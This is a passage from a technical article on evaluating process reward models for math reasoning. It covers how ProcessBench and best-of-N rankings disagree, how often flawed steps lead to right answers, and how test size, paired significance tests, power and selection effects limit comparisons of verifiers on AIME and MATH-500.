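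PRMBench also uses a broader definition of error than most verifiers do. Two of its categories cover redundant steps and circular reasoning, and a redundant step can be true. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on redundancy, no better than random, and 73.7 on statements that contradict known facts. A low overall score can therefore mean that a verifier was never trained to flag redundant steps.

### The reversal

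In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested verifiers on both single steps and whole solutions, and got opposite rankings. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on three kinds of labels: labels from people, labels from a larger language model that judged the steps directly, and labels from continuations, where a step counted as correct if any of its eight continuations reached the known answer. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks, using the product rule.

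| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order on ProcessBench is the reverse of the order on best-of-8. The top and bottom rows differ in both training solutions and labels, so comparing them cannot establish that the labels caused the reversal. The first two rows use identical solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels. Switching from continuations to a judge lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 points and raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4 points.

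The ProcessBench half of this reversal is better supported than the best-of-8 half. The verifier trained on human labels leads by 16.4 points on ProcessBench and is ahead on every part except GSM8K. On best-of-8 it trails by one point, and about 0.7 of that comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where it scored 37.1% against 41.9%. Scoring each solution by its lowest step would have raised its best-of-8 average from 64.9% to 65.6%. The safer reading is that best-of-8 barely separates two verifiers that differ greatly in their ability to find errors.

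A second reversal involves the outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is about a tenth of its size. The larger model has the higher best-of-8 average, 68.9% to 67.6%, but on ProcessBench it scored 38.9 and the smaller model scored 73.5. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because the outcome model was trained to score whole solutions. To get step scores from it, the Qwen team had to split each solution into pieces and score them one by one.

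Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch with PRMBench. They ranked seven verifiers by PRMBench score and by best-of-8 score, and the agreement between the two rankings was −0.05, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal. Math-Shepherd-7B, for example, scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on best-of-8 (74.3% to 73.4%) but lower on PRMBench (47.0 to 65.5). But the seven best-of-8 averages lie within 2.4 points of one another, and a random order would also give an agreement close to zero.

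The two measures can also agree. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained only on solutions where the continuations and the judge identified the same step as the error. It beat all three verifiers in the table on both tests.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Best-of-N scoring gives full credit for a right answer reached by wrong steps, so a verifier can score higher by missing an error. Suppose the pool for the number-base problem contains only Candidate B, which has a slip but reaches the right answer, 70, and Candidate C, which omits the condition on b and answers 78. A strict verifier detects B's slip and gives it 0.1, but misses C's omission and gives it 0.4, so it returns 78 and fails. A lenient verifier detects neither error, gives B 0.9 and C 0.8, and returns 70, so it succeeds despite finding fewer errors than the strict one.

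If the pool also held Candidate A, which is correct throughout, the strict verifier could choose it without lowering its score. Strictness lowers the score most on problems where sound solutions are rare.

A verifier can learn this leniency from continuation labels. A model that continues from B's false step without making another mistake gets the bases 14 and 56 and the correct answer, 70, so the false step is labeled "correct". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such labels make the actual error hard to locate.

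How much this matters depends on how common such solutions are. The table below shows the share of ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers in which annotators found flawed steps. Its last two columns show how often two of the Qwen team's verifiers located the first error in these flawed solutions. Both verifiers started from the same model, and the one with continuation labels was trained on the public Math-Shepherd data. GSM8K has only seven such solutions, too few to compare verifiers.

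| Part | Right answers with a flawed step | Located, continuation labels | Located, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | – | – |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 4.3% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 1.2% | 28.2% |

On the hardest subset, more than half of the right answers rest on a faulty argument. This share rose with difficulty for every generator Zheng and colleagues used, and no model had a notably higher share than the rest. All twelve generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the shares may differ for current models.

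Some process reward models seem to judge mainly the final answer rather than the steps leading to it. The Qwen team checked which step each verifier scored lowest in each candidate solution. For four verifiers, including Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, it was the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of cases. The share was far lower for Qwen's own two verifiers on the same solutions. Under the product or minimum rule, the lowest step score has the most influence on which solution is chosen, so the other four act much like outcome reward models.

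Checking only final answers can also hide large differences in which solutions get chosen. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) combined one Qwen verifier's step scores for 32 candidates per MATH-500 problem in two ways, by the product and by the geometric mean, which removes the penalty for length. The two rules chose different solutions on 216 of the 500 problems. On 149 of those, both choices had the right answer, and the final scores were 372 and 369 correct answers. Nobody checked the steps of the chosen solutions, so we don't know whether one rule tends to pick sounder arguments.

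### When only the answer will be used

Flawed reasoning arguably doesn't matter if nobody will read the solution. Someone who needs only a number from 0 to 999 gains nothing from a verifier that rejects a correct answer because the steps were wrong. Best-of-N accuracy measures the benefit to that person directly, while ProcessBench measures the ability to find errors in the steps, which may or may not help.

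The Qwen team used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to guide a search in which the generator proposed eight versions of each step and the verifier chose one to continue from. Average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when the outcome reward model chose among eight finished solutions. The process reward model's lead of almost 40 points on ProcessBench therefore became a gain of only 0.1 points in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts eventual success, as a verifier trained on continuations does, may suit search better than one that judges whether the current step is correct.

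An early error also does less harm if the generator later corrects it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that estimates, at each step, the chance that correct reasoning goes wrong and the chance that faulty reasoning is corrected. It learned from a fifth of PRM800K and a larger number of solutions labelled only by their answers. In a search that keeps several partial solutions at once, it beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 5.6% on average.

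The reply does not apply to the other uses of verifiers. If a verifier supplies the reward in training, accepting B reinforces the slip, which will give wrong answers on other problems. Reviewers who rely on a verifier to flag bad steps, and anyone who wants a proof, need the ability that ProcessBench tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy.

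Even where only the answer counts, there is little reason to use the verifier that scored highest on best-of-8 in the comparison of labels. It averaged 65.9%, while a majority vote over the same eight candidates scored 66.2%.

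## How large a difference 30 or 500 problems can show

Many of the gaps between verifiers on MATH and AIME are only one or two percentage points. A gap that small may reflect a real difference in ability, or one verifier may have been lucky with the problems or the candidate solutions. With 30 problems, statistics can rule out luck only if the gap is very large, while 500 problems can be enough for gaps of three or four points.

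### Where chance enters

The AIME's organisers could have set 30 other problems of the same standard, and the verifier that did better on the actual 30 might have done worse on those. The generator could also have written different candidate solutions to the same problems. A generative verifier adds more randomness because it samples its critiques, so it can judge the same solution differently on two runs.

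Averaging scores over several solution pools reduces the effect of which candidate solutions were sampled, and averaging over several runs of a generative verifier reduces the effect of randomness in its critiques. But these repeated runs all use the same problems, so only adding problems can reduce the effect of which ones were chosen.

Error bars can be small even when a result could change considerably on different problems. Lightman and colleagues plotted how much their scores varied when they drew different subsets of the 1,860 solutions to each problem. All of those solutions belonged to the same 500 problems, so the plot does not show how much the scores would change on another 500. A reward model that only returns numbers normally gives the same scores every time it runs on a fixed pool of solutions. Its spread across runs is then zero, which does not show how precise the measured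 result is.

### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. For a verifier that succeeds on a share p of n independent problems, it is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In about 95% of cases, the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

| Problems | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% range | Standard error at p = 0.9 |
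|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | ±17.9 | 5.5 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 | 0.4 points |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so halving it takes four times as many problems. Lightman and colleagues reported a score of 78.2% for their process reward model on MATH-500. That score has a standard error of 1.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.6% to 81.8%.

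If two verifiers were tested on different sets of problems, errors in both scores would affect the gap between them. At p = 0.5, the standard error of the gap would be 12.9 points with 30 problems each and 3.2 points with 500 each. Testing both verifiers on the same problems is usually much more precise, because a hard set lowers both scores.

### Comparing two verifiers problem by problem

When two verifiers choose from the same solution pool, they agree on most problems: both succeed or both fail. Those problems add nothing to the gap. The comparison depends on the discordant problems, where one verifier succeeds and the other fails. (Every discordant problem is also a mixed problem.) If only the first verifier succeeds on b problems and only the second succeeds on c, then

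gap = (b − c) ÷ n

Now suppose that the verifiers are equally good. Each discordant problem is then as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With d = b + c discordant problems, the chance that exactly k of them favour the first verifier is C(d, k) ÷ 2^d, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

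p = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, m)] ÷ 2^d

where m is the smaller of b and c. This is the exact sign test, also known as the exact version of McNemar's test. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

A 5–0 split gives p = 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625, which misses the 5% significance level, while a 6–0 split reaches it with p = 2 × 1/64 = 0.031. So on one year's AIME, a gap must be at least six problems, or 20 points, to be significant under the exact test. From 2027, with only 15 new problems a year, six problems will be 40 points.

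A gap of six problems is the smallest that can be significant, and only if the weaker verifier gets none of the discordant problems right. A 7–1 split also has a gap of six, but it is not significant (p = 0.070). The table shows the narrowest significant split for several numbers of discordant problems.

| Discordant problems | Narrowest significant split | Gap on 30 problems | Gap on 500 problems |
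|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 20.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 9 | 8–1 | 23.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 12 | 10–2 | 26.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 15–5 | 33.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 33–17 | – | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 61–39 | – | 4.4 points |

If two verifiers disagree on 50 of the MATH-500 problems, one must be right on at least 33 of them for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.033), since a 32–18 split gives p = 0.065. The required gap is 16 problems, or 3.2 percentage points. Similar verifiers disagree less often, so a smaller gap between them can be significant.

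On MATH-500, the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues beat their outcome reward model by 29 problems. If the two verifiers' successes were independent, they would disagree on about 187 problems, and a 29-problem lead would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. Verifiers tend to fail on the same hard problems, so these two probably disagreed on far fewer, which would make the evidence stronger. The outcome reward model's 14-problem lead over majority vote is less secure, because it is significant only if the two disagreed on about 40 problems or fewer.

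On the 84 AMC problems, the process reward model led by only 4.1 points, or between three and four problems. A gap that small could not be statistically significant, whichever problems each verifier got right.

### Stricter and looser versions of the test

The exact test's false-alarm rate never exceeds its nominal 5%, but on small sets it is far lower, so the test also misses real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated this rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. It averaged 2.0% overall and 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer.

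They recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. A 7–1 split then gives 0.039 instead of 0.070. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, but it did in every scenario they tried. It lowers the minimum difference for AIME from six problems to five, which is still almost 17 points, because a 5–0 split gives 0.0625 − 0.03125 = 0.031.

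A one-sided test also makes significance easier to reach, because it counts only splits in favour of one verifier and so halves the exact p-value. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which introduces a way for language models to exchange information without text, reports a one-sided exact test on 500 questions in which a 3.6-point lead over an earlier method was significant and a 1.8-point lead was not. On another benchmark with 12,032 questions, a 1.4-point lead was significant at the 0.1% level. A one-sided test is fair only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results and would have treated a loss the same as a tie.

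Researchers can also set a standard that their data cannot meet. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that its registered plan required p < 0.05 from five pairs of results, but the smallest p-value possible with five pairs was 0.0625. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies the exact test to its main benchmarks but reports no significance results for the smaller ones, on the grounds that they have too few samples. Readers still need some measure of uncertainty for the gaps on those smaller benchmarks.

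### How many problems a comparison needs

A test will often miss a real difference that is only just large enough to be significant. If the threshold for significance is 3.2 points and one verifier really is 3.2 points better, the measured gap will fall below the threshold about half the time. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

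For a paired comparison, the number of problems needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r − δ²) ÷ δ²

where δ is the true gap and r is the share of discordant problems. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, the first for the 5% level and the second for 80% power. For a gap of 3 points with 10% of problems discordant, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0009) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 860

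MATH-500 has about a 57% chance of detecting the same gap, which is too low to be reliable. For an 80% chance, the true gap must be about 3.9 points if 10% of the problems are discordant and 5.6 points if 20% are. With all 5,000 MATH test problems, the required gaps would fall to 1.3 and 1.8 points.

With 30 AIME problems, the exact test will usually miss even a very large difference. Suppose only the better verifier succeeds on 30% of problems and only the worse one succeeds on another 10%, a true gap of 20 points. The test would find the better verifier significantly ahead only about 31% of the time. Gaps that do reach significance are also likely to be exaggerated. A measured gap must be at least 20 points to be significant, so a true lead of 5 points can reach significance only if the measured lead is at least four times the true one.

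*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked the formula on real results. For three pairs of language models, Kotawala drew repeated samples of the size the formula prescribed, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of them. Among 40 comparisons on four public benchmarks, all seven with gaps of 2 points or less missed the 80% power target, while all those with gaps above 5 points met it. Those benchmarks are generally larger than MATH-500.

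Many sample-size calculators are designed for two separate samples, and Kotawala also describes the easy mistake of adjusting their output for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, three of the five formulas and programs examined then gave 515 problems instead of the correct 1,028.

The formula also needs an estimate of how often the verifiers will disagree, and a small pilot may give a poor one. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the items added after the five-item pilot varied more than the original five, so the smallest effect the study could detect was larger than planned. One effect had a p-value of 0.021 with 12 items but changed sign with 25.

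### Why more solutions do not replace more problems

Tests in which a verifier accepts or rejects single solutions can seem much larger than they are. A verifier that judges 64 solutions to each of 30 AIME problems makes 1,920 judgments. If these were independent, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be only 1.1 points.

They are not independent, because a verifier that misunderstands a problem will tend to misjudge many of its solutions. The within-problem correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if judgments on the same problem are no more alike than judgments on different problems, and 1 if the verifier is always right or always wrong on all the solutions to a problem. With m solutions per problem, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

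design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 64 solutions per problem and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.3 = 19.9. The 1,920 judgments are then equivalent to 1,920 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 96 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.1 points. Sampling a thousand solutions per problem would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent judgments cannot exceed 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100.

The right value of ρ depends on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, which implies a correlation of one third. For a comparison of two verifiers, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their results. It can be low if both misjudge the same problems, but it can also be very high. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code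 editing with 13 repetitions of each task, found design effects for paired differences between 2.4 and 12.4, and at the upper end the 13 repetitions gave little more information than one.

Scores can also be less reliable when a test's problems resemble one another. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematical model on problems generated from templates, each of which yields many variants of one question. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

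Qiu sorted the MATH-500 problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty level. Samples made up of 12 whole groups varied almost three times as much as the baseline because their mix of easy and hard problems differed. The excess looked like the effect above, but it disappeared when every sample had the same mix. Researchers who use only part of MATH-500 to save money should therefore keep its balance of subjects and levels.

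### How much repeated sampling can help

Extra solutions and repeated runs do still have value, because they reduce the part of the error that comes from sampling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how large that part is. Wang, a researcher at Meta, calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Their variances add up:

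total variance = data variance + prediction variance

If researchers average K answers per question, the prediction variance falls to 1/K of its original size and the data variance stays the same.

For MATH-500, Wang used about 1,000 answers to each question from each model and compared the models in pairs. The standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of the standard error due to sampling. If the ratio is exactly half, averaging many answers to each question reduces the total standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, the same reduction as using five times as many questions with one answer each.

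Wang also found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. For scores near 50% on MATH-500, this is 2.2 points, so a gap would need to be about 4.4 points to be significant.

These measurements come from models that solve problems and may not fully apply to verifiers that choose among solutions. Unlike two models, which generate their answers separately, two verifiers tested on a shared pool choose from the same solutions, so some of the sampling noise should cancel out of the difference between their scores. That leaves less noise for averaging to remove. To find out how much noise cancels, researchers would need to draw several pools for the same problems and publish the result for each problem and pool.

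Miller advises against removing sampling noise by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next word. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, the model always correctly answers the questions where that chance was above one half and always misses the rest. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance due to the questions. The same could happen to a generative verifier that is unsure about many solutions.

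### The dispute over standard formulas

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks report any statistics. Miller, at Anthropic, wanted to change this by providing formulas that are easy to apply. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed, then justifies the usual standard errors and 95% intervals.

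To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. In his fictional example, one model scores 65.5% on the 5,000 MATH problems and another 63.0%, with a correlation of 0.50 between their results. The gap of 2.5 points has a standard error of 0.7, so it is significant. On MATH-500 the standard error would be about 2.1 points, so the same gap could easily be luck. Miller's sample-size calculation suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

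Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that results need error bars but argue that these formulas make them too short when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller sets and also appeared when they compared two models on the same questions.

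The standard formula fails visibly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A verifier that succeeds on all 30 AIME problems gets a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. When Bowyer and colleagues applied the formula to real results on the 15 problems of the 2025 AIME II, some error bars had zero width and others extended past 100%.

For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval, available in ordinary statistics packages, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 30 successes out of 30, both give a lower limit of about 89%. To compare two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both accuracies and the correlation between the models' results. They found that bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow on small sets.

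The table gives p-values for several splits between two verifiers on a set of 30 problems.

| Split | Exact test | Mid-p test | Standard paired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| 4–0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| 5–0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 6–0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 7–1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

Two equally good verifiers that disagree on four problems will split them 4–0 or 0–4 one time in eight, yet the standard formula treats a 4–0 split as significant. Bowyer and colleagues are therefore right that the formula understates the uncertainty on AIME. The exact test avoids this problem because it counts outcomes instead of relying on a normal approximation, but it gives no range for the size of the difference.

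The choice of method matters much less on MATH-500. In Kotawala's simulations of paired results on 500 questions, every test had a false-alarm rate within about one percentage point of 5%. The exact test detected real differences about three percentage points less often than the mid-p test. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formulas work on large test sets, but they see no single size at which the formulas become safe and argue that their alternatives are just as easy to use. Arawjo has since qualified that advice. His simulations also led him to warn against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, but he found that the Bayesian method for paired results gets worse beyond about 125 items, so it suits AIME better than MATH-500.

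### When only these problems matter

All of these calculations assume that the problems represent a wider population. If the only question is which verifier chose more correct answers on the 2025 AIME, the one with 18 did better than the one with 15. Kotawala points out that the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no statistical test. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the goal is to know those particular answers. Sampling noise still matters in such cases if the claim is about how the verifiers would usually do on these problems, rather than on one pool or in one run.

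Most people who compare verifiers want to know which one to use on new problems, so the standard error should include the variation from which problems happened to be in the test set. Lightman and colleagues drew the 500 problems in MATH-500 at random from 5,000 test problems. If a claim is only about those 5,000, rather than new problems in general, the standard error at p = 0.5 falls by about 5%, from 2.2 to 2.1 points. The AIME problems are not a random sample from any list, so treating them as one requires an assumption about what other problems the organisers might have set.

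A small test set can be enough when the problems are so hard that success by luck is almost impossible. Wang accepts a sample size of one in extreme cases, such as a model solving an important open problem. But the difficulty of AIME problems doesn't justify using fewer of them to compare verifiers. A verifier only has to pick one of a few candidates, so even a random choice will often be right.

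## Rankings of several verifiers: how the order changes

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared six verifiers on long solutions in which the generator often corrects its own mistakes. The generator, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, wrote 64 candidates per problem, and each verifier scored a candidate by its last step. The team also tested the verifiers on the labelled steps of 800 solutions. Three of the verifiers were already public, and the team trained the other three: PRM-PRM800K on OpenAI's human labels, PRM-MS on the public Math-Shepherd data, and their own verifier on labels from a language model. The table gives the best-of-64 results as numbers of problems solved.

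| Verifier | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 (of 500) | F1 on labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' own | 8 | 408 | 0.828 |
| MathShepherd-7B | 8 | 389 | 0.523 |
| PRM-MS | 7 | 379 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 5 | 388 | 0.768 |
| PRM-PRM800K | 4 | 356 | 0.758 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 4 | 377 | 0.512 |

The team's own verifier is first or joint first in every column, but the order of the others depends on the column. MathShepherd-7B is joint first on AIME, second on MATH-500 and fifth on labelled steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is fourth on AIME, third on MATH-500 and second on labelled steps.

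The F1 score here, unlike the one in ProcessBench, combines precision (the share of accepted steps that are right) with recall (the share of right steps that the verifier accepts), which favours lenient verifiers. PRM-MS accepted 99.4% of the right steps and MathShepherd-7B only 37.6%. Uniformly low scores do no harm in best-of-64, so MathShepherd-7B can do well there and badly at judging steps. The F1 of 0.758 listed for PRM-PRM800K looks like a misprint, because its precision and recall give 0.769, which would move it from joint third to second.

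On AIME, the largest gap between any two verifiers is four problems. The p-value for a gap of this size is lowest when the two verifiers disagree on only four problems and the same one is right on all four. Even then, the exact sign test gives p = 0.125, so none of the 15 pairs can differ significantly. On MATH-500, the 52-problem gap between the best and worst verifiers would be significant however many problems they disagreed on. The best verifier's 19-problem lead over MathShepherd-7B is significant only if the two disagreed on about 80 problems or fewer.

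Yang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on different solutions to the same 30 AIME problems, written by a smaller model. The team kept ten solutions per problem, of which at most two were right. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B chose correctly on 11 problems and MathShepherd-7B on 8, the reverse of their earlier order. When the team split the solutions into steps at blank lines instead of at words such as "wait", the scores were 10 and 9.

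Differences this small can suggest a pattern that isn't real. The paper reports that the new verifier's advantage over the average of its rivals grows with difficulty, from 0.4 points on grade-school problems to 6.0 on MATH-500 and 8.0 on AIME. On AIME, that advantage is 2.4 problems, and the new verifier has no advantage over MathShepherd-7B.

Some reversals may be real. In the table, PRM-MS beats PRM-PRM800K by 4.6 points on MATH-500, but when the team trained verifiers from a 14-billion-parameter model on the same two datasets, the one trained on PRM800K led on MATH, 81.0% to 77.0%. Chance is a less convincing explanation for gaps that large on hundreds of problems, although the paper gives no problem-level results to check this.

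The order changes more sharply in the best-of-64 results of Zhang and colleagues at Qwen. Six of their twelve verifiers tied on AIME 2024 with 6 problems correct each, but the same six ranged from 398 to 439 on MATH-500. The outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B led on AIME with 11 problems, four more than any other verifier, but came seventh on MATH-500 with 410. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had 7 on AIME and was joint first on MATH-500 with 439. The four-problem gap between them on AIME cannot be statistically significant, but the 29-problem gap on MATH-500 must be, because two verifiers with those scores can disagree on at most 151 problems, and even that much disagreement would give a p-value of about 0.02.

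### Seven solutions and a quarter of the average

A large test can also have a part with very few solutions. ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach the right answer by flawed steps, but only 7 of them come from GSM8K, one of its four parts. Zhang and colleagues weighted the four parts equally when they averaged the verifiers' success at finding the first errors in these solutions, so those 7 determine a quarter of the average.

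One of those seven solutions is worth 14.3 points in its own column and 3.6 points in the average. The effect on the order is visible among the weaker verifiers:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Published average | Share of all 521 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 4 of 7 | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 3 of 7 | 27.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 27.4% | 21.5% |
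| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 3 of 7 | 36.2% | 12.4% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 2 of 7 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 20.1% | 23.5% | 21.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 1 of 7 | 13.8% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0 of 7 | 18.1% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 11.7% |

The two RLHFlow verifiers are the clearest case of the order changing. The Deepseek version did better on all three large parts but has the lower average, because it found none of the seven GSM8K errors and the Mistral version found one. Skywork-PRM-7B ranks first in this group by the published average, but would rank third if it had missed one more GSM8K error. It ranks fourth by the share of all 521 solutions.

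Counting every solution equally also has a drawback, because half of them come from Omni-MATH, the hardest part. Weighting the parts equally is reasonable when each is large enough to give a reliable score, but a part with seven solutions has a standard error of 19 points at 50% accuracy. The ranking at the top is the same under both weightings, with Qwen's two released verifiers and the one trained on PRM800K in the lead.

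### How often the order comes out wrong

Suppose one verifier really is 5 points better than another, and they disagree on 20% of problems. The better one alone succeeds on 12.5% of problems and the worse one alone on 7.5%. On n problems, the better verifier's lead has

mean = 0.05 × n

standard deviation = √(n × (0.20 − 0.05²))

On 30 problems, the expected lead is 1.5 problems and the standard deviation is 2.4, so the lead will often be negative. On 500 problems, the expected lead is 25, but the standard deviation is only 9.9. The table gives the resulting chances, rounded.

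| Problems | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| 30 | 66% | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

One year's AIME therefore ranks the worse verifier higher about one time in five. From 2027 there will be 15 new problems a year, and these will identify the better verifier only slightly more often than chance. MATH-500 almost always ranks the two correctly, although with a true gap of 5 points the measured difference will sometimes not be statistically significant.

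A ranking of six verifiers depends on 15 such comparisons, and many of the true gaps will be smaller than 5 points. If the true gap between two verifiers is 1 point and the rate of disagreement is the same, even a 500-problem test would rank them in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

### Why the top verifier looks better than it is

A verifier ranks first partly because it is good and partly because of luck. If all the verifiers are equally good, the ranking is due to luck alone, and the top score overstates that verifier's ability. The overstatement grows with the number of verifiers compared.

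The size of this effect is easy to estimate. When any two of k equal verifiers disagree on a share r of the n problems, the best score exceeds the average score by about

m × √(r ÷ 2n)

where m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two verifiers, 1.27 for six and 1.63 for twelve. With r = 20%, the best of six equal verifiers will lead the average by about 7.3 points on 30 problems and 1.8 points on 500. For twelve verifiers, the figures are 9.4 and 2.3 points.

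The same reasoning gives the expected gap between the best and worst verifiers. If six verifiers were equally good at choosing solutions, the gap would typically be about 4.4 problems on AIME and 18 on MATH-500. In Yang and colleagues' table, the gaps are 4 and 52. The AIME gap is about what equal verifiers would produce. The MATH-500 gap is much larger, although the middle four verifiers on that test are within 12 problems of one another and could well be equal.

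Researchers also distort rankings when they use the test set to choose a verifier's settings. A verifier may have several scoring rules, and training usually produces several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different times. Three rules and five checkpoints make 15 versions. If these are equally good and any two disagree on 5% of problems, reporting the best one adds about 5 points on AIME and 1.2 points on MATH-500. This can move the verifier up the ranking even though the chosen version is no better than the others.

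Changing only the scoring rule can greatly alter a verifier's rank. In one of the Qwen team's comparisons, a 72-billion-parameter generator wrote eight solutions per problem, and each of 11 process reward models chose one. EurusPRM-Stage2 came last on MATH with the product rule, at 85.1%. With the minimum rule for every verifier, it scored 88.6% and was joint fifth. On the average of seven benchmarks, it rose from joint last to third.

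In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained one model to solve problems and criticise each of its own steps. They compared its criticism with that of seven process reward models, using the test labels to choose the best acceptance threshold for each of the seven on every dataset. The new model still had the highest average F1, at 67.4%, despite the advantage this gave the other seven. But those seven scores are too high as estimates of performance on new problems, where nobody would know the best threshold in advance. The labels also came from GPT-5-mini instead of people, and the new model had learned from critiques by the closely related GPT-5.

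### Evidence from repeated runs

The best evidence on how much rankings change from run to run is about generators. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine models with 20 random seeds each on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and 40 problems from the 2023 AMC. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing, so a new seed gives new answers to the same problems.

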